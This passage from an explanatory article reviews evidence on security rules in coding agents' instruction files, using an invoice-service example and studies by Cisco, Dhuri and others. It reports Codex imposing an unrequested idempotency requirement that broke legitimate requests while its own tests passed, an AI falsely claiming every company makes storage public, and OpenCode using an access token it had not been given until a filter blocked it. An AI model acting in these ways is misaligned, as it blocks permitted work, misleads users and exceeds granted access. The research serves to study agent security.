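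Project CodeGuard is a more detailed collection of security rules that Cisco released in October 2025 and later donated to CoSAI, an industry coalition. Its authorization rule, as listed in Tessl's *cisco/software-security*, covers IDOR and permissions based on roles, attributes or relationships. A version of the guidance in Tessl's *Authorization & Access Control (Project CodeGuard)* tells the agent to grant permissions explicitly and return a 403 when no rule allows a request. The rule is not set to apply to every task, which saves space in the context, but the agent or its software then has to recognize that a request for, say, a spreadsheet export involves authorization.

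CodeGuard's authors cannot know which field identifies an invoice's owner. Wiz, a security company that publishes its own ready-made files, advises that the best one is customized to the organization. For the invoice service, a general rule might be "Check permission on every request." A project rule could be:

```markdown
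## Invoice access
- `invoice.owner_id` is the customer who owns the invoice.
  `invoice.created_by` is the employee who entered it and gives no access.
- In endpoints, load invoices only with `invoice_for(action, invoice_id)`
  from `access.py`. Never call `get_invoice` there.
- If these rules do not cover a new action, ask who may perform it.
```

Suppose a colleague asks for an endpoint that exports an invoice and doesn't mention access. With the general rule, the agent knows the endpoint needs a check but has to choose which field to check. If it picks `created_by`, the endpoint will reject every customer's request for their own invoice. With the project rule, the agent calls the shared function, which rejects owners because nobody has added "export" to their permitted actions. Under the rule's last line, the agent should ask about this instead of deciding for itself. If nobody is there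 to answer, the refusal is inconvenient but exposes no data.

The general rule's one advantage is that it covers data nobody has written a rule for yet. If the company adds private messages next year, the invoice rule won't apply to them, but the general one may lead the agent to add a check. A file could reasonably contain both rules.

### Cisco's test of CodeGuard

In *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*, thomas-bartlett describes how Cisco tested its own CodeGuard rules by giving the same 2,717 prompts to two GPT-5 agents. One agent had no tools, while the other could look up 22 of the rules and was instructed to check for relevant coding guidelines before writing code. Cisco then scanned the code with Semgrep and, where possible, CodeQL.

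| Set of prompts | Prompts | Findings without CodeGuard | Findings with CodeGuard | Snippets with no findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's own, based on OWASP categories | 680 | 107 | 65 | 88.8% → 92.2% |
| SecurityEval | 121 | 66 | 27 | 68.6% → 85.1% |
| CyberSecEval | 1,916 | 242 | 172 | 91.2% → 93.1% |
| All | 2,717 | 415 | 264 | not given |

Findings fell by 36% overall, and the drop was statistically significant for each set of prompts. Cisco wrote the rules, so it had an interest in the result, and it deliberately matched the first set of prompts to those rules. Without that set, findings still fell by 35%, from 308 to 199 across the two outside benchmarks.

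The experiment is much less informative about authorization, because its two scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, found none of the 30 access-control flaws collected by Duarte and colleagues. A scanner can recognize SQL injection by tracing user input through the code into a database query, but a missing ownership check leaves no comparable path to trace. In its documentation, Semgrep describes IDOR as difficult to find with static tools and advises developers to write down the expected permissions and test them.

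Cisco's count might not have changed even if CodeGuard had led the agent to add a correct ownership check to a hundred programs. Most of the test cases were also single-file snippets, which have little room for code that handles several users with different rights.

Cisco also did not test whether the code worked. In its example, the agent had to write a function that decodes data from a request. Without CodeGuard, the agent wrote code that reads the data as pickle, a Python format that can run an attacker's commands. With CodeGuard, it wrote code that reads the data as JSON, which is much safer, but any existing client that sends pickle data would get an error.

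The agent also looked up the rules by calling tools, so the experiment did not test a file that loads at the start of every session. Its result is closer to that of putting relevant security reminders in a task prompt, which reduced many kinds of flaws but helped less with authorization.

### Files that discourage checks or demand too many

In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026), Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller tested whether a bad instruction file makes code less secure. They wrote files that presented short, direct code as good engineering and defensive checks as clutter, without ever using the word "security". One version recommended this style and another demanded it. Claude Code and two configurations of another agent, OpenCode, then completed 36 tasks with and without the files.

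The share of secure completions changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern. Of 204 pairs of attempts at the same task, one with a file and one without, 15 were secure only with the file and 15 only without it, which is about what chance would produce. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

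All 36 tasks concern memory-safety flaws in C and C++, such as reading past the end of a stored list, and none concerns authorization. The files included an instruction that internal code should trust data that another component has already checked. A similar instruction for the invoice service might be "Endpoints can assume that middleware has checked access." The study did not test an instruction like this. The instruction would be harmless if the middleware checked access to every invoice, but it could expose data on any route that bypassed the middleware.

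An instruction file meant to improve an agent's code can make it worse. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word file of security and reliability rules and used hidden tests to check their work on up to 20 small projects, some of which involved access control. Codex's score fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

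The cause was a rule that requests a client might send twice must include an *idempotency key*, a label that lets the server recognize a repeated payment and avoid charging the customer again. The file gave payments and webhooks as examples and instructed agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex also required the key on other endpoints, including one that issued credentials to programs. Legitimate requests without the key then failed, although Codex's own tests passed.

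Codex's interpretation was defensible, and access rules could be misapplied in the same way. An agent that followed "Check permission on every request" just as strictly could require a login on the registration page. Andročec found something similar when a general ownership rule led agents to add logins to applications that had no users. Listing the exceptions in a rule makes such errors less likely.

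The file prevented no flaws in this experiment because the agents wrote none of the kinds Dhuri checked for, with or without it. A nearly identical text did better in an earlier experiment, which Dhuri reported in *Specification Before Generation* (2026). With the text placed before 50 single prompts, five models produced 11 medium- or high-severity scanner warnings, compared with 53 without it. The access tasks in that experiment covered topics such as password storage and safe redirects, and neither version of the text contained an ownership rule.

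### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of an authorization rule in a repository's instruction file. The closest evidence is an evaluation in Tessl's registry of add-ons for coding agents. Agents with the CodeGuard authorization guidance averaged 93% on six scenarios, which Tessl lists as a 1.45-fold improvement. That would imply about 64% without the guidance, but Tessl's *guydemo/authguard* page marks several of the comparison runs as failed. The guidance also does not specify any project's roles or owner fields, and an agent loads it when relevant instead of at the start of every session.

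Broader studies of instruction files do not fill the gap. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed such files well but did not perform significantly better on coding tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also detected no improvement in correctness on three Python projects. The files in the second study mostly contained style guides and notes on architecture, which an agent can often work out from the code. An access rule may be more useful because it can supply a decision that the code doesn't contain.

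Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same invoice project with no instruction file, with the general rule, and with the project rule, and asking each time for an export endpoint without mentioning access. Sending requests to the endpoint as an invoice's owner, another customer and an administrator would show whether the code omits necessary checks or blocks users who should have access.

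### Instructions and enforcement

Many practitioners object that an instruction cannot guarantee an outcome. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes how the writers' team at the consultancy Thoughtworks took over an AI-built tool for assembling marketing videos. The AI recommended making the file storage public and claimed that every company did this. It offered a private alternative only after a person firmly refused. The team concluded that a model can misunderstand or ignore a rule in a prompt, so anything essential needs an automatic check that blocks unsafe code.

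Claude Code has some built-in controls that can block an action, but Yan estimates that only 4.4% of the security rules in CLAUDE.md files have a control that covers the whole rule, or about 16% by a looser standard. These controls restrict what the agent does while it works, such as running a particular command, so they cannot stop one customer from reading another's invoice in the finished application.

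Koul and colleagues still load a file of security rules into every session. They argue that the file makes secure code more likely from the start, and that automatic checks should catch the agent's mistakes. They give no figures for the file's effect, but it could help even if the agent sometimes ignores it. Suppose an agent omits ten authorization checks without the file and five with it. If tests catch 90% of omissions, an average of one would reach customers without the file and half as many with it.

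In one test in Dhuri's experiment, an instruction file and a request filter worked together. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project. With a file that prohibited using credentials the agent had not been given for the task, it tried to use the token in only one run, and the filter, which sat in front of the server, blocked the request. Five runs are too few to show that the file caused the change.

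A project rule can also make an automatic check possible. For example, a developer who has put all invoice access in one file can test for code that avoids it:

```python
from pathlib import Path

def test_invoices_load_only_through_access_module():
    for path in Path("app").rglob("*.py"):
        if path.name != "access.py":      # defines get_invoice and invoice_for
            assert "get_invoice" not in path.read_text(), path
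```

This would have caught the unprotected download endpoint in the first version of the invoice program, regardless of how the agent interpreted its instructions. It would not catch an endpoint that queries the invoice table directly, or one that calls `invoice_for` to check read permission and then changes the invoice. Finding those requires sending requests as different users and comparing the responses with the company's rules. If the agent also writes these tests from the instruction file, a mistake in the file will produce wrong code and a test that the wrong code passes.
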